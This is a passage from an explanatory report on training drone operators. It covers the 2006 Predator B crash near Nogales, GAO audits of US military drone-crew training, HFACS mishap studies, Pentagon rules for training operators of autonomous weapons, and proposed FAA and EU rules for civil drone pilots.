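The problem is worse because people learn to distrust one function at a time, as the Berlin study found. Suppose that the failures in the middle row come in three equally common kinds, such as a missed fault, a wrong diagnosis and a frozen display. An operator would then meet each kind on average once every 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of work. Only about 7 per cent of operators would meet all three in their first year, whereas a simulator session could include all three in one morning.

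Forgetting adds to the problem. In the meta-analysis of physical skills described earlier, people lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice. Spotting a silent failure is a different kind of skill, so this is only a rough guide. But if that skill fades at a similar rate, about four in ten operators in the middle row would lose over half the benefit of one failure before the next one occurred.

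Simulators cannot easily reproduce how rare failures are at work. Two failures an hour is 2,000 times the assumed real rate, and trainees soon learn to expect them. At the real rate, each hour of training would have about a one in 1,000 chance of containing a failure, so the trainee would almost certainly finish the session without practising how to handle one. Instructors have to choose between frequent failures, which teach people what to do, and long quiet stretches, which show whether they are still watching.

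In the Berlin experiment, missing one fault was enough to change how the warned group behaved, so each participant could be truly surprised only once. Observing 50 people's first failures, each after three hours without a fault, would therefore require 50 participants and at least 150 hours of simulator time. This helps explain why experiments tend to use small samples and frequent failures.

An employer can partly make up for the rarity of failures at work by running short training sessions throughout the year. Twelve one-hour sessions, eight of them with a single failure, would give an operator eight failures a year, compared with an average of 1.6 at work. The other four sessions should have no failure. If every session had one, a trainee who hadn't found it near the end of the hour would know it was still coming and start looking for it in a way that nobody does at work.

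## The 2006 Predator B crash near Nogales

The fault that led to the loss of a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona, was common, unlike the rare failures that are hard to train for. A log in the drone's ground station showed that its control consoles had frozen 16 times since mid-December 2005. When one froze in the early hours of 25 April 2006, the pilot switched control to the console beside it, where a lever was in the position that cut off the engine's fuel. The drone glided down for about 17 minutes and hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

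US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the drone, which had a 66-foot wingspan, and used it to patrol the border. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. The crash was the first unmanned aircraft accident that the NTSB had investigated (NTSB, 2007). The fullest accounts are the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP.

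### Two consoles, one lever

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, side by side. The pilot normally flew from the left one while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the right. Either console could do either job, so the pilot could switch to the other if one failed. But this meant the same levers had different functions depending on the console's role. The condition lever, for example, controlled the engine on the pilot's console and the camera's iris, which adjusts how much light enters, on the other.

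| Lever position | Console flying the drone | Console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris locks |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the air | Iris narrows |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If control then passed to the right-hand console, the engine stopped. The checklist for a frozen console therefore required the pilot to match the levers before transferring control. It also required a pilot in each seat, and under CBP's procedures the avionics technician was to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist.

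### From a frozen screen to a stopped engine

Before take-off, the technician could not connect the left console to the drone, and the manufacturer's support staff advised him to swap the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both consoles then worked, and the drone took off nearly two hours late. The NTSB later objected that the swap might have moved an unresolved fault to the backup console.

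The pilot took over from a colleague at 3 a.m. Later, his lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data. He told the Border Patrol agent he needed the other seat, and the agent left the ground station. The pilot then checked the ignition and the stability system, the first two of five settings on the checklist. He didn't use the checklist and missed the third setting, the lever that stops the engine. He told investigators he was in a "hurry". The technician twice advised him to switch consoles but did not take the second seat.

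The transfer happened at 3:32:57, according to recorded data. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on the lower screen. The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The right-hand console's upper screen was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't normally need it. The lower screen did not rank its warnings by urgency. The audible alarm used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant the drone had lost its satellite connection.

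According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had frozen too. It had not, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. He had about two minutes before the ground station lost all data from the drone at 3:35:03.

### What the lost-link routine could not do

The crew decided to let the automation recover the drone. When a Predator B loses its radio link, it turns to a preset heading, climbs at full power and follows a preset route until the link returns. It cannot land by itself, so if the link never returns, it eventually runs out of fuel and crashes. The technician switched off the ground transmitter to start this routine. He and the pilot each described the idea as his own.

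The routine could steer the drone but could not make it climb without an engine. The drone had an automatic restart, but this worked only with the condition lever forward and the satellite connection on. Once the engine stopped, the drone ran on its battery and switched off some equipment to save power, including the satellite connection, so the automatic restart could not work. Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that such backups gave the operators a false sense of security.

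The instructor arrived soon after the technician had switched off the transmitter. He looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong positions. But by then the drone had descended too low for the ground station's radio signals to reach it.

The NTSB also found that pilots did not know what path the drone would first take after losing its link, or what could happen if the lost-link altitude was set wrong. Before take-off, another pilot had set the initial altitude for the lost-link routine to 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the drone moved to an area where it had to stay above 14,000 feet.

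Air traffic controllers also lost track of the drone, because it had switched off the transponder that reported its identity and altitude. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a second letter, sent to the FAA, says the controllers expected the drone to return to its airfield, as it had after earlier lost links. CBP had changed the route without telling them. The pilot reported the lost link at about 3:40 but did not give them the route, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency. By then the drone, which could weigh up to 10,000 pounds, was descending through airspace open to other aircraft.

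### The pilot's training and permission to fly

The pilot had 3,571 flying hours, including 519 on the Predator A, an earlier model with a simpler engine. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, five of them in training. CBP required 200 hours in manned aircraft and 200 in drones of any type, which he far exceeded. But the Predator A's console had no condition lever to match, so his experience on that model could not have taught him the step he missed.

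General Atomics had no Predator B simulator at the time and did all its flight training with the real aircraft. The pilot's training form listed his course as complete on 24 March 2006, a month before the crash, although he had not done five of its 32 items:

- mission planning and briefing
- handover on the ground
- handover in the air
- the mission monitor's workstation
- operational mission procedures

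The handover items sound relevant, but it is unclear whether they covered switching between consoles. The NTSB found no specific training on this in the records it received. The syllabus mentioned emergency procedures but did not list which ones a trainee should practise. The pilot might therefore still have had a gap in his training even if he had finished the course.

Normally, an Air Force representative reviewed pilots' training records, and CBP then decided whether to accept them. CBP had no fully trained representative of its own. Before the Air Force had given its approval, General Atomics asked CBP's trainee representative to add the pilot to the approved list. The trainee agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor was in the ground station whenever the pilot flew.

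On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a hangar across the airfield's ramp, and the pilot had to call him on a mobile phone. The condition was sensible, since the instructor recognised the mistake as soon as he saw the levers, but nobody enforced it. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative refused to approve the pilot because of the missing training.

### Training, oversight or design?

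The NTSB named two probable causes, the pilot's failure to use the checklist when he switched consoles and the instructor's absence. It listed three contributing factors: repeated and unresolved console failures, General Atomics' inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme.

The missed checklist was partly a training failure, because the NTSB also concluded that the pilot was not proficient in emergency procedures. The missing instructor and CBP's weak surveillance were failures of oversight. The statement of cause does not mention the lever's two functions or the confusing warnings, but the first two recommendations in the letter to CBP address them.

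A fully trained pilot would probably have matched the levers. The checklist was at the console and listed only five settings, and a pilot who had rehearsed the switch would have known why the lever mattered. Even after missing that step, a better-prepared pilot might have suspected the engine when the drone began to lose altitude. In July 2004, the crew of a US Coast Guard drone very similar to the Predator B accidentally cut off its fuel after switching positions, but they restarted the engine and saved the aircraft.

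That incident is also the best evidence against relying on training, because a different crew made much the same mistake on another General Atomics aircraft 21 months before the Nogales crash. Carrigan and colleagues attribute the error to mode confusion, a lapse in awareness of which mode the system is in. They recommend a lockout that blocks the transfer until the levers match, because designers should expect operators to make mistakes.

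Sixteen failures between mid-December and late April is a rate of about 44 a year. If half of these led to a switch in flight, and a well-trained pilot forgot the lever once in every 100 switches, one drone would lose its engine about every four or five years, and a fleet of ten would have about two engine losses a year. Better training could reduce the error rate further, but a lockout would prevent this error even when the pilot was in a hurry.

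The lockout would not have made the pilot competent, though. If the engine had stopped for another reason, he would have faced the same screens and alarm tone, with no more practice at interpreting them. The NTSB's chairman, Mark Rosenker, asked why CBP had tolerated console failures that nobody would accept in a cockpit, but he also insisted that "the pilot is still the pilot", according to AINonline's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007).

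The military version of the Predator B had an accident involving a similar design problem in June 2020. Aerossurance's *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion* (2021) quotes the official finding that the design of the pilot's console substantially contributed. The condition lever was close to the flap lever, with no markings, colour difference or guard to tell them apart.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reported a closer parallel. In March 2025 a civil drone took off in Warwickshire while a second pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range of that controller, the setting and a software bug together cut power to the motors. The drone fell from 60 metres with its parachute disabled.

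### What CBP changed

The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP. By October 2007 CBP had reviewed its programme and developed new policies, procedures and training, which the NTSB said gave CBP much stronger control. The NTSB had also heard of a proposed lockout for mismatched levers, but could not judge the change because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details it had asked for.

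Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that General Atomics changed its hardware and software to prevent accidental shutdowns. In a 2012 survey, they asked 39 pilots and camera operators, two-thirds of them CBP employees and the rest contractors, whether various measures were in place.

| Measure the NTSB had recommended | Type | Crew who agreed it was in place |
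|---|---|---|
| Prevent accidental engine shutdowns | Design | 34 of 39 |
| Adequate visual warnings of critical faults | Design | 28 |
| Adequate audible warnings | Design | 24 |
| Find and correct the causes of frozen consoles | Maintenance | 28 |
| Train pilots in what the drone does after losing its link | Training | 38 |
| Ensure proficiency in emergency procedures | Training | 30 |
| Keep a backup pilot available | Staffing | 26 |
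| Record telephone calls to and from the ground station | Oversight | 4 |

These are opinions, and Concannon worked for General Atomics, but the crew were still willing to criticise the consoles. Twenty-one of the 39 disagreed that the controls reflected modern human factors engineering, and 13 agreed. Nine said their organisation did not require yearly recurrent training in the drone's systems and emergency procedures. The survey suggests that CBP and General Atomics dealt with the accidental shutdowns but left crews with consoles that many still found badly designed. It did not test whether any of the pilots could handle a frozen console.

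### Manual flying among civil drone pilots

The Nogales crew turned to an automatic function that the failure had partly disabled. A civil drone pilot did something similar in Wallsend, north-east England, on 13 December 2019, according to the AAIB's *DJI M600 Pro* (2020).

The drone, a six-rotor aircraft weighing 12.8 kilograms, was surveying a construction site automatically. It had climbed to about 65 feet when compass interference switched it out of automatic flight and into a mode that kept it level and held its height but let it drift with the wind unless the pilot steered. The pilot pressed "return to home" several times, but that function also needed the compass. Within about ten seconds, he and his observer, who was also a pilot, had lost sight of the drone behind some trees. It hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the fault began and fell into the empty garden.

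The pilot never moved the joysticks, although the drone would have responded to them and the controller was in radio contact throughout. He didn't recognise that he had to take over, or recognised it too late, so the accident doesn't show that he flew badly by hand. The drone had entered the same mode a few weeks earlier and he had landed it safely, but on that flight he was already using the joysticks. As with the airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested, being able to handle the aircraft didn't guarantee that he would understand an unexpected failure.

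In 2018 the pilot and the observer had both practised flying in this mode and dealing with a drone that flies away, and they had voluntarily taken an extra day of training. Neither had practised emergencies since. They flew often but mostly in automatic modes, and the pilot had 44 hours of flying, six of them on this type. They needed two hours of recent flying to renew their permit each year, but none of it had to be manual. The procedure in the operator's manual was to announce the change of mode, hold the drone in a hover and check that they could control it. They had so little time before the drone disappeared that they would have had to do this from memory.

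The AAIB recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, require commercial operators to practise emergencies routinely and to specify how their pilots would keep up their manual skills. The regulator accepted this and issued a safety notice in June 2020. The notice "strongly recommends" regular practice rather than requiring it, but inspectors were also to check permit applications for emergency handling and pilot training. The AAIB closed the recommendation as adequately answered, according to its *DJI M600 PRO Wallsend, Tyne and Wear 13 Dec 2019 Accident*. The operator gave its pilots refresher training in emergencies and in flying without the automatic modes.

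Mode changes have continued to surprise pilots. In June 2023 a Malloy T150 drone crossed a programmed boundary near Lincoln while its pilot was flying it manually, and it switched itself to an automatic mode. The pilot reduced the throttle and switched back to manual, but lost control because the throttle was too low. The AAIB reported that the operator no longer uses the manual mode. That prevents a repeat of this accident, but pilots who never fly manually will be less prepared if the automatic modes fail and they have to fly manually.

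## How the US military trains drone crews

The US Air Force flies the MQ-9 Reaper, the military version of the drone that crashed near Nogales. New Reaper pilots spend about nine months on courses before they join a unit. The Army has trained soldiers to fly its larger drones in 20 to 33 weeks, and the services train people to fly the smallest drones in about two weeks. These figures come from *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO found that many pilots got too little practice after their courses.

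### How a Reaper pilot qualifies

A Reaper's crew works from the ground. The pilot flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator points the cameras and other sensors. In 2015 all Air Force drone pilots were officers. Some had transferred from manned aircraft, temporarily or permanently, and others had specialised in drones from the start.

The specialists began with five months of basic training. They flew a small manned aircraft for 39 hours, learned to fly by instruments in a simulator, then studied the fundamentals of drone flying in a classroom. Pilots who came from manned aircraft skipped this basic training. Both groups then spent four months learning to fly a particular drone, usually at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico.

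Drone pilots start their training in a real aeroplane. A student who has flown through cloud and turbulence knows what the numbers on a screen stand for. Instrument flying is also similar to flying a drone, because a pilot on the ground cannot feel the aircraft move.

After the course, pilots trained with their new unit until it considered them qualified for its missions. They then began continuation training, the Air Force's name for recurrent training. Yearly rules set the number of training flights for each of the seven missions that Reaper and Predator units performed. Pilots could log some of the required tasks in either a simulator or the aircraft, and could make up missed simulator hours with extra flying. The squadron commander decided how many tasks a flight had to include to count.

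The other services chose different people and trained them differently:

| Service and drone, 2015 | Who flew it | Basic training | Course on the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Reaper or Predator | Officers | 5 months | 4 months |
| Army Shadow, Hunter or Gray Eagle | Enlisted soldiers, overseen by officers | 8 weeks | 12 to 25 weeks |
| Marine Corps Shadow | Enlisted marines, overseen by officers | 5 months with the Air Force, then the Army's 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
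| Navy Fire Scout | Helicopter pilots | Already qualified | 7 to 8 weeks |

The Army did not give its drone pilots experience in manned aircraft, but it taught all of them to operate the sensors as well. A soldier who has done both jobs is better able to notice when the other crew member makes a mistake, but soldiers then have to split their practice time between the two jobs.

### Shorter courses for small drones

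People who fly small drones usually do so alongside another job. In 2015 their training lasted about two weeks for drones weighing up to 20 pounds, and between two weeks and three months for the next size up. In August 2025 the Army opened a three-week course for small drones, the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, at Fort Rucker in Alabama.

Three weeks would be far too short for a Reaper pilot, who may share airspace with airliners, talk to air traffic controllers and hand control to another crew in mid-flight. Mistakes with an aircraft of that size also cost more. A small drone is cheap by comparison and makes only short flights. Its operator has to prepare it, fly it, change its batteries and often repair it, usually without a technician nearby.

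The short course differs from the long one in content as well as length. Steering a small, fast drone by hand through a video feed may take more manual skill than supervising a Reaper on autopilot. This skill is also likely to fade in soldiers who fly only occasionally, so units should plan refresher sessions before they send anyone on the course.

### How GAO checked the training

GAO carried out its audit between July 2014 and May 2015. For the Air Force, it examined a year of training records from the seven Predator and Reaper units at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that had the same seven required missions. It left out four other units whose missions differed. For the Army, it relied mainly on the Army's own recent review of its Shadow units and did not check that review's methods.

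GAO also sent questionnaires to headquarters, training commands and randomly selected units, and held 18 focus groups with pilots at five bases. It warned that neither the focus groups nor the Creech records represented all drone pilots. The percentages below therefore describe only those seven units in one year, though Creech had more Predator and Reaper units than any other Air Force base.

### Plenty of flying, too little practice

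On average, 35 per cent of pilots in the seven Air Force units completed the year's training for all seven missions. At least 91 per cent completed the training for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (gathering information about an enemy), but only 26 per cent completed it for air interdiction (diverting or destroying an enemy's military potential).

Creech officials said that pilots regularly flew only one or two of the types of mission they had to train for. The Air Force let pilots count operational flights towards their training, so they met the requirements for those missions but not for the others. Officials also said that pilots on an operation cannot perform every task that a training flight would include. Dedicated training made up less than 2 per cent of the hours flown at Creech.

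These pilots flew a lot, so general skill decay is unlikely. They lacked practice in tasks that their daily work did not include, much as an airline pilot may fly every week without ever flying by hand at high altitude. Some of them had not broken any rule. The commander of three of the seven units had dropped the training requirement for four missions that year because he was short of pilots and other resources.

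The Army had the opposite problem, because many of its pilots hardly flew. Its review rated each Shadow unit by the hours it had flown in training during the year:

| Shadow units | Over 440 hours | 340 to 440 hours | Under 340 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home bases (65) | 1 | 3 | 61 |
| Deployed (13) | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| At the training school (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The 61 units in the lowest band averaged 150 hours, less than half of what they needed to reach the next band. Under the Army's system, a unit in the lowest band is untrained in at least one of its essential tasks. Deployed units did much better, which suggests that many crews got practice on deployment that they should have had beforehand.

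A unit's total flight hours are a crude measure of its pilots' competence. Two pilots could have flown most of the hours, and the total does not show what anyone practised or how well. The Army's readiness levels were a better measure, which tracked a pilot's progress from individual skills to working in a crew and then in a larger unit. But the reports that commanders used to choose units for deployment left out these levels and merged each Shadow unit's training data with that of the larger unit above it. Officials admitted that they had declared units available to deploy and later learned that many of the pilots had not finished their readiness-level training.

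### Why pilots missed their training

The Air Force had filled only 83 per cent of the drone pilot posts it thought it needed, and the Secretary of the Air Force said pilots were working 13- to 14-hour days, six days in a row. In all seven Air Force focus groups, pilots blamed understaffing for their lack of training. The general who led Air Combat Command wrote that units had done "virtually no continuation training" since 2007 because the demand for operations had been constant.

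The training squadrons at Holloman had only 63 per cent of their planned staff, so they trained fewer new pilots. That left units with nobody to spare as instructors, which prolonged the shortage. A longer syllabus would have made it worse.

In the Army, the problem was more often how units used their pilots' time. Soldiers in every Army focus group described mowing lawns, cleaning buildings or standing guard. One pilot had flown 36 training hours in three years, when the minimum was 24 hours a year. Many Shadow units belonged to infantry brigades, and pilots and several officials said the brigades' commanders did not understand what drone pilots had to practise. The Army's review also found that some warrant officers overseeing these units were not qualified and current on the aircraft.

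The Army was also short of experienced instructors because it had added drone units quickly. Candidates for its Gray Eagle instructor course were supposed to be sergeants with at least 200 hours of drone flying. They were also supposed to have reached the top readiness level and flown within the past 60 days. From October 2012 to February 2015, the Army waived at least one such condition for 73 (39 per cent) of the 186 pilots who took its instructor courses. In fiscal year 2015 it stopped waiving the conditions on readiness level and recent flying, which concern proficiency, but could still waive those on rank and flying hours.

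In 2010, GAO reported that drone crews also had limited access to the restricted airspace where they could train. GAO's follow-up audit, *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), again listed lack of airspace as an obstacle to training, along with poor facilities and units' inability to fly more than one drone at a time. It found that 61 of 73 Army units had flown less than half of the 340-hour minimum in fiscal year 2015.

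Most of these causes lie outside the training courses themselves. For example, a pilot assigned to guard a gate cannot practise during that time, even if a good simulator is available. The initial courses may have had weaknesses, but the audit's evidence suggests that the main causes were staffing and commanders who gave training a low priority.

### What happened to the recommendations

GAO made three recommendations in 2015, and the Department of Defense agreed with all of them. GAO asked the Army to report drone pilots' readiness to the leaders who decide on deployments. The Army did not do this exactly as GAO had proposed, but since May 2016 it had held monthly meetings at which senior leaders reviewed the readiness of aviation units, including drone units. GAO accepted this after receiving the documents in November 2023.

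GAO also asked the Army to reduce the risk from inexperienced instructors. The Army put more simulators in its units and granted fewer waivers to students entering the instructor course. The share of students who received one fell from 31 per cent in fiscal year 2015 to 3 or 4 per cent in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and GAO closed the recommendation.

The third recommendation was still open in August 2025. GAO wanted the department's planned strategy for drone training to cover how the services would work together, since several of them flew similar aircraft. The department had a draft by 2016 but never issued it. In March 2025 it withdrew its agreement with the recommendation, arguing that each service is responsible for its own training and that drones had become too varied for a single strategy. GAO replied that the department could issue more than one strategy, and that variety did not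 prevent the services from coordinating. GAO's argument is stronger, because although a Reaper and a hand-launched drone need different courses, instructors for both could share what they know about teaching people to handle a lost radio link.

The Air Force's staffing has improved a great deal. By May 2024 it had filled 115 per cent of its authorised drone pilot positions, according to GAO, and it no longer borrowed pilots from manned aircraft. Its special operations command had begun to give crews a year away from operations after every six months on them, and Air Combat Command planned to give its crews six months away for every six months on from October 2025. This should give pilots time to train, but GAO's updates include no new completion rate to compare with the earlier 35 per cent, so they do not show whether pilots use the time to practise their neglected missions.

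The Army's progress is harder to judge. In 2020 it split drone operators into two occupations, one for the Shadow and one for the Gray Eagle, and it gave commanders a better way to calculate the flying hours they needed. GAO had also asked the Army for a plan on airspace and facilities, and in July 2024 it still considered that request unfulfilled. The Army had by then decided to retire the Shadow, but that does not solve the difficulty of finding places to fly.

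The Army also told GAO that 98 per cent of students graduated from its drone school, and took this as a sign that it was selecting suitable people. GAO was unconvinced because Army officials had said that senior leaders pressed the school to get students through, which makes the graduation rate weak evidence of competence. GAO recommended comparing entry test scores with later performance in units, but the Army never did.

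### What 221 mishaps show about training

The Army ordered its 2015 review partly to learn whether training had contributed to drone mishaps in combat. According to GAO, the review found that drones had a higher mishap rate than other Army aircraft, and officials said training shortfalls had contributed.

*Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2006), by Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, is the best-known attempt to measure such causes across the services. They used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to code the causes in reports on 221 US military drone mishaps over ten years. HFACS sorts human causes into four levels: what the operator did, the conditions at the time, supervision, and the wider organisation. In the Nogales crash, for example, skipping the checklist belongs to the first level, the confusing lever to the second and the absent instructor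 to the third.

Human factors played a part in 133 of the 221 mishaps, or 60 per cent. The researchers used a statistical model to find which conditions tended to accompany operators' errors and rule-breaking. In the Air Force, these conditions involved the technology and the crew's thinking, such as where they directed their attention. In the Army, they involved organisational processes, crew coordination, and attitudes and behaviour. The Navy's list was longer and included inadequate supervision. Slips in practised skills were more common in the Air Force, and deliberate rule-breaking was more common in the Army.

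HFACS has no separate level for training. In the Defense Department's version, a poor training programme counts as an organisational process, while poor training within a unit counts as inadequate supervision. Both categories also include problems that have little to do with training, so the Army's result could reflect errors caused by weak training, heavy workloads or bad procedures.

A later article in Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions training problems more directly. Robert Nullmeyer, a research psychologist working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, told a conference that equipment had been the main cause of Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2006, but that human error accounted for 83 per cent of recent ones. He said the main problems included gaps in skill and knowledge, fixating on one thing, and poor crew coordination.

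The share of mishaps involving human error can rise without crews getting worse. Suppose a fleet has 100 mishaps, 60 involving human error and 40 caused only by equipment. If engineers cut the equipment failures to 12 and crews perform the same, human error accounts for 60 of 72 mishaps, also 83 per cent. This cannot fully explain the Predator's figures, because the magazine reported that the Predator's overall mishap rate was rising too.

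### The limits of coding accidents

HFACS can show which problems repeatedly occur together, so that an air force knows where to look. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) searched 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents for such patterns.

A study of investigators' reports cannot show what would have happened with better training. Researchers can code only what the investigators wrote down, and an investigator who never asked for the training records will not report a gap in them. An investigator who knows how a flight ended may also see poor judgement in a decision that looked reasonable at the time.

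Coding also leaves out the flights that went well. Nearly all the Shadow units at home bases were in the lowest training band, so almost any mishap there would have involved an undertrained unit, even if training played no part. To find out whether poor training contributes to mishaps, the Army would need to compare mishaps per flight hour in well-trained and poorly trained units that flew similar missions in similar weather.

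Raw mishap counts are also hard to interpret because they don't account for hours flown. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* reported 271 Air Force drone mishaps from fiscal year 2011 to 2017, about 39 a year with no clear trend. The steady count could mean that nothing improved, or that crews flew more hours and had fewer mishaps per hour.

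In *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (2024), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues applied HFACS to 77 newer accidents and other mishaps with medium or large drones, using reports from nine investigation bodies over 12 years. Human factors contributed to 42 of them, or 55 per cent. That is close to the 60 per cent in the older military study, but the two sets of reports differ too much for the small drop to mean anything.

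The more useful finding is that many of the mishaps involved poor decisions, which tended to occur alongside problems with the technology and with the operator's state of mind. If those problems helped cause the poor decisions, practising stick movements would do little to prevent them. Crews would need to practise making decisions with confusing displays and incomplete information, and designers would need to make the displays clearer.

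### When the drone finds or follows targets itself

Some drones can now recognise objects in their camera images or follow one the operator has picked. The operator then does less steering and searching, but has to judge whether the software has found the right object.

The main US policy on training for armed systems of this kind is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed drones, although someone watching an unarmed drone's video can just as easily accept a wrong label from the software.

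The 2023 directive requires each such weapon to have its own training, doctrine and procedures, as well as rigorous testing. Together, these must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request the operator's input before continuing. The operator's job is partly like a robotaxi assistant's, since both may have to answer a question about a scene they have only just started to look at.

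The directive also requires the services to certify that operators have completed training in what the system can do, and to review that training periodically. Commanders and operators must both understand the limits of the system's autonomy. The system's controls must make sense to a trained operator, show the system's status and give a clear way to switch functions on and off. It is sensible to set requirements for both training and controls, because training cannot make up for a missing status display.

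Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They include operator-supervised systems that protect bases from sudden or very large attacks. The training requirement still applies to these weapons and is important because an operator may have only seconds to override them.

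Like the EU's rules for trading staff, the directive leaves the details to the organisations it regulates. It sets no minimum hours, pass mark or interval between refresher courses. The GAO audits show that this is risky, because the Army and the Air Force often failed to meet the detailed training requirements they already had for ordinary drones.

The Berlin experiments suggest that these operators need to practise with each way the software can fail. They should see it miss an object, mislabel one, and switch from tracking one vehicle to tracking another that looks similar.

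The final test should also measure whether trainees catch the software's errors. If the software labels 100 vehicles and gets five wrong, a trainee who accepts every label scores 95 per cent without catching a single error. Instructors should therefore record how many of the wrong labels the trainee rejected. They should also record how many correct labels the trainee rejected, because an operator who distrusts everything makes the software useless.

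Refresher training will be harder to measure than it was for the Predator. If the services go on counting operational flights as practice, an operator could log hundreds of hours in which the software followed the right vehicle and never needed correcting. The operator would meet the flying requirement but learn to stop checking the software. Software updates add another difficulty, because a new version may fail in situations the old one handled well. An operator who qualified on the old version would need at least a briefing on the changes and a short test with examples that the new version gets wrong.

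## Civil rules for one person supervising many drones

Two people on the ground operate an Air Force Reaper drone, but drone delivery companies want one person to supervise many aircraft at once. US civil rules allow this only by special permission. Under those rules, the government tests each pilot. In August 2025, the FAA proposed approving the company instead and leaving it to train the people who oversee its fleet.

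### The test for small-drone pilots

Commercial pilots of small drones work under rules called Part 107. The FAA finalised them in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*. Applicants must be at least 16 and score 70 per cent on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as airspace, weather, emergency procedures and decision-making. Every 24 months, pilots must take a free online course, which in 2021 replaced retaking the test.

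No examiner watches the applicant fly, so someone can qualify without ever touching a drone. That is easier to defend when the drone is light and the pilot can see it. Part 107 requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and fly only one at a time, although the FAA can waive both conditions. More than 480,000 people have registered as remote pilots under these rules. They had to know the regulations to be certified, but they did not have to show that they could steer a drone by hand if its automatic mode failed, as the Wallsend drone's did.

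### What the FAA has proposed

The proposed rule, Part 108, covers flights beyond visual line of sight, where nobody watches the drone directly. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies would have to fill two positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and for making sure all staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones in flight and intervene when necessary. Neither position would require an FAA pilot certificate, but people in both would have to pass a government security check.

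Flight coordinators would need at least five hours' experience on the particular make and model of drone, supervised by a qualified colleague, and then five hours every 12 months to stay current, according to *Part 108 explained*, a guide to the proposal by the drone school Pilot Institute. The FAA wants drones with "simplified user interaction", which keep themselves stable and accept only a limited set of commands, so the coordinator would not steer by hand. Manual skill would therefore matter much less than diagnosing problems and deciding whether to intervene.

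The training a company would have to provide depends on which of two approvals it needs. An operating certificate, for larger fleets, heavier drones or busier areas, would require a formal training programme and a safety management system. A permit for lower-risk work generally would not require either, although some permits would have their own training requirements. A delivery permit would allow a company up to 100 drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs just under 80 pounds empty, so Amazon would need a certificate.

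A trainee is unlikely to see a serious problem in five hours. If a drone has one every 1,000 flying hours, as in the earlier example of rare failures, a trainee who watches one drone for five hours has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one. Watching 20 drones for the same time raises the chance to only about 10 per cent. Meeting the minimum would show that someone has sat through normal operations. A company that wanted its coordinators to recognise failures would have to add simulator sessions.

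The proposed limits on working hours also favor the employer. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 a week, with ten hours' rest in every 24 and one day off a week. The Air Force drone pilots who complained that they had no time to train also worked about 14 hours a day.

The proposed Part 108 does not set a single number of drones per coordinator. The manufacturer would state a ratio in its operating instructions, and the FAA would judge each company's plan to fly several drones at once. Some of the experts in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* found the proposed rule's distinctions about supervision inconsistent, including those on when one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet.

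None of this was in force in early December 2026, because the FAA had not issued a final rule. An executive order had set a deadline of 1 February. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and the decision to reopen public comments in January. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December. In July Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final rule would be very close to what was already public. Companies continue to rely on waivers and exemptions until the rule is issued.

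### The European approach

The European Union also gives the company more responsibility as flights become riskier, but it keeps the role of remote pilot. EU law defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for conducting a drone's flight safely, including someone who only monitors an automatic flight and remains able to change its course. A person doing a flight coordinator's job in Europe would therefore normally be a remote pilot under EU law.

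Implementing Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights within the pilot's sight fall into the "open" category, where pilots of most drones take an online course and a multiple-choice exam. Flying closer to people with some heavier drones requires a second exam and practice that the pilots organise themselves. As in the United States, no examiner has to watch them fly.

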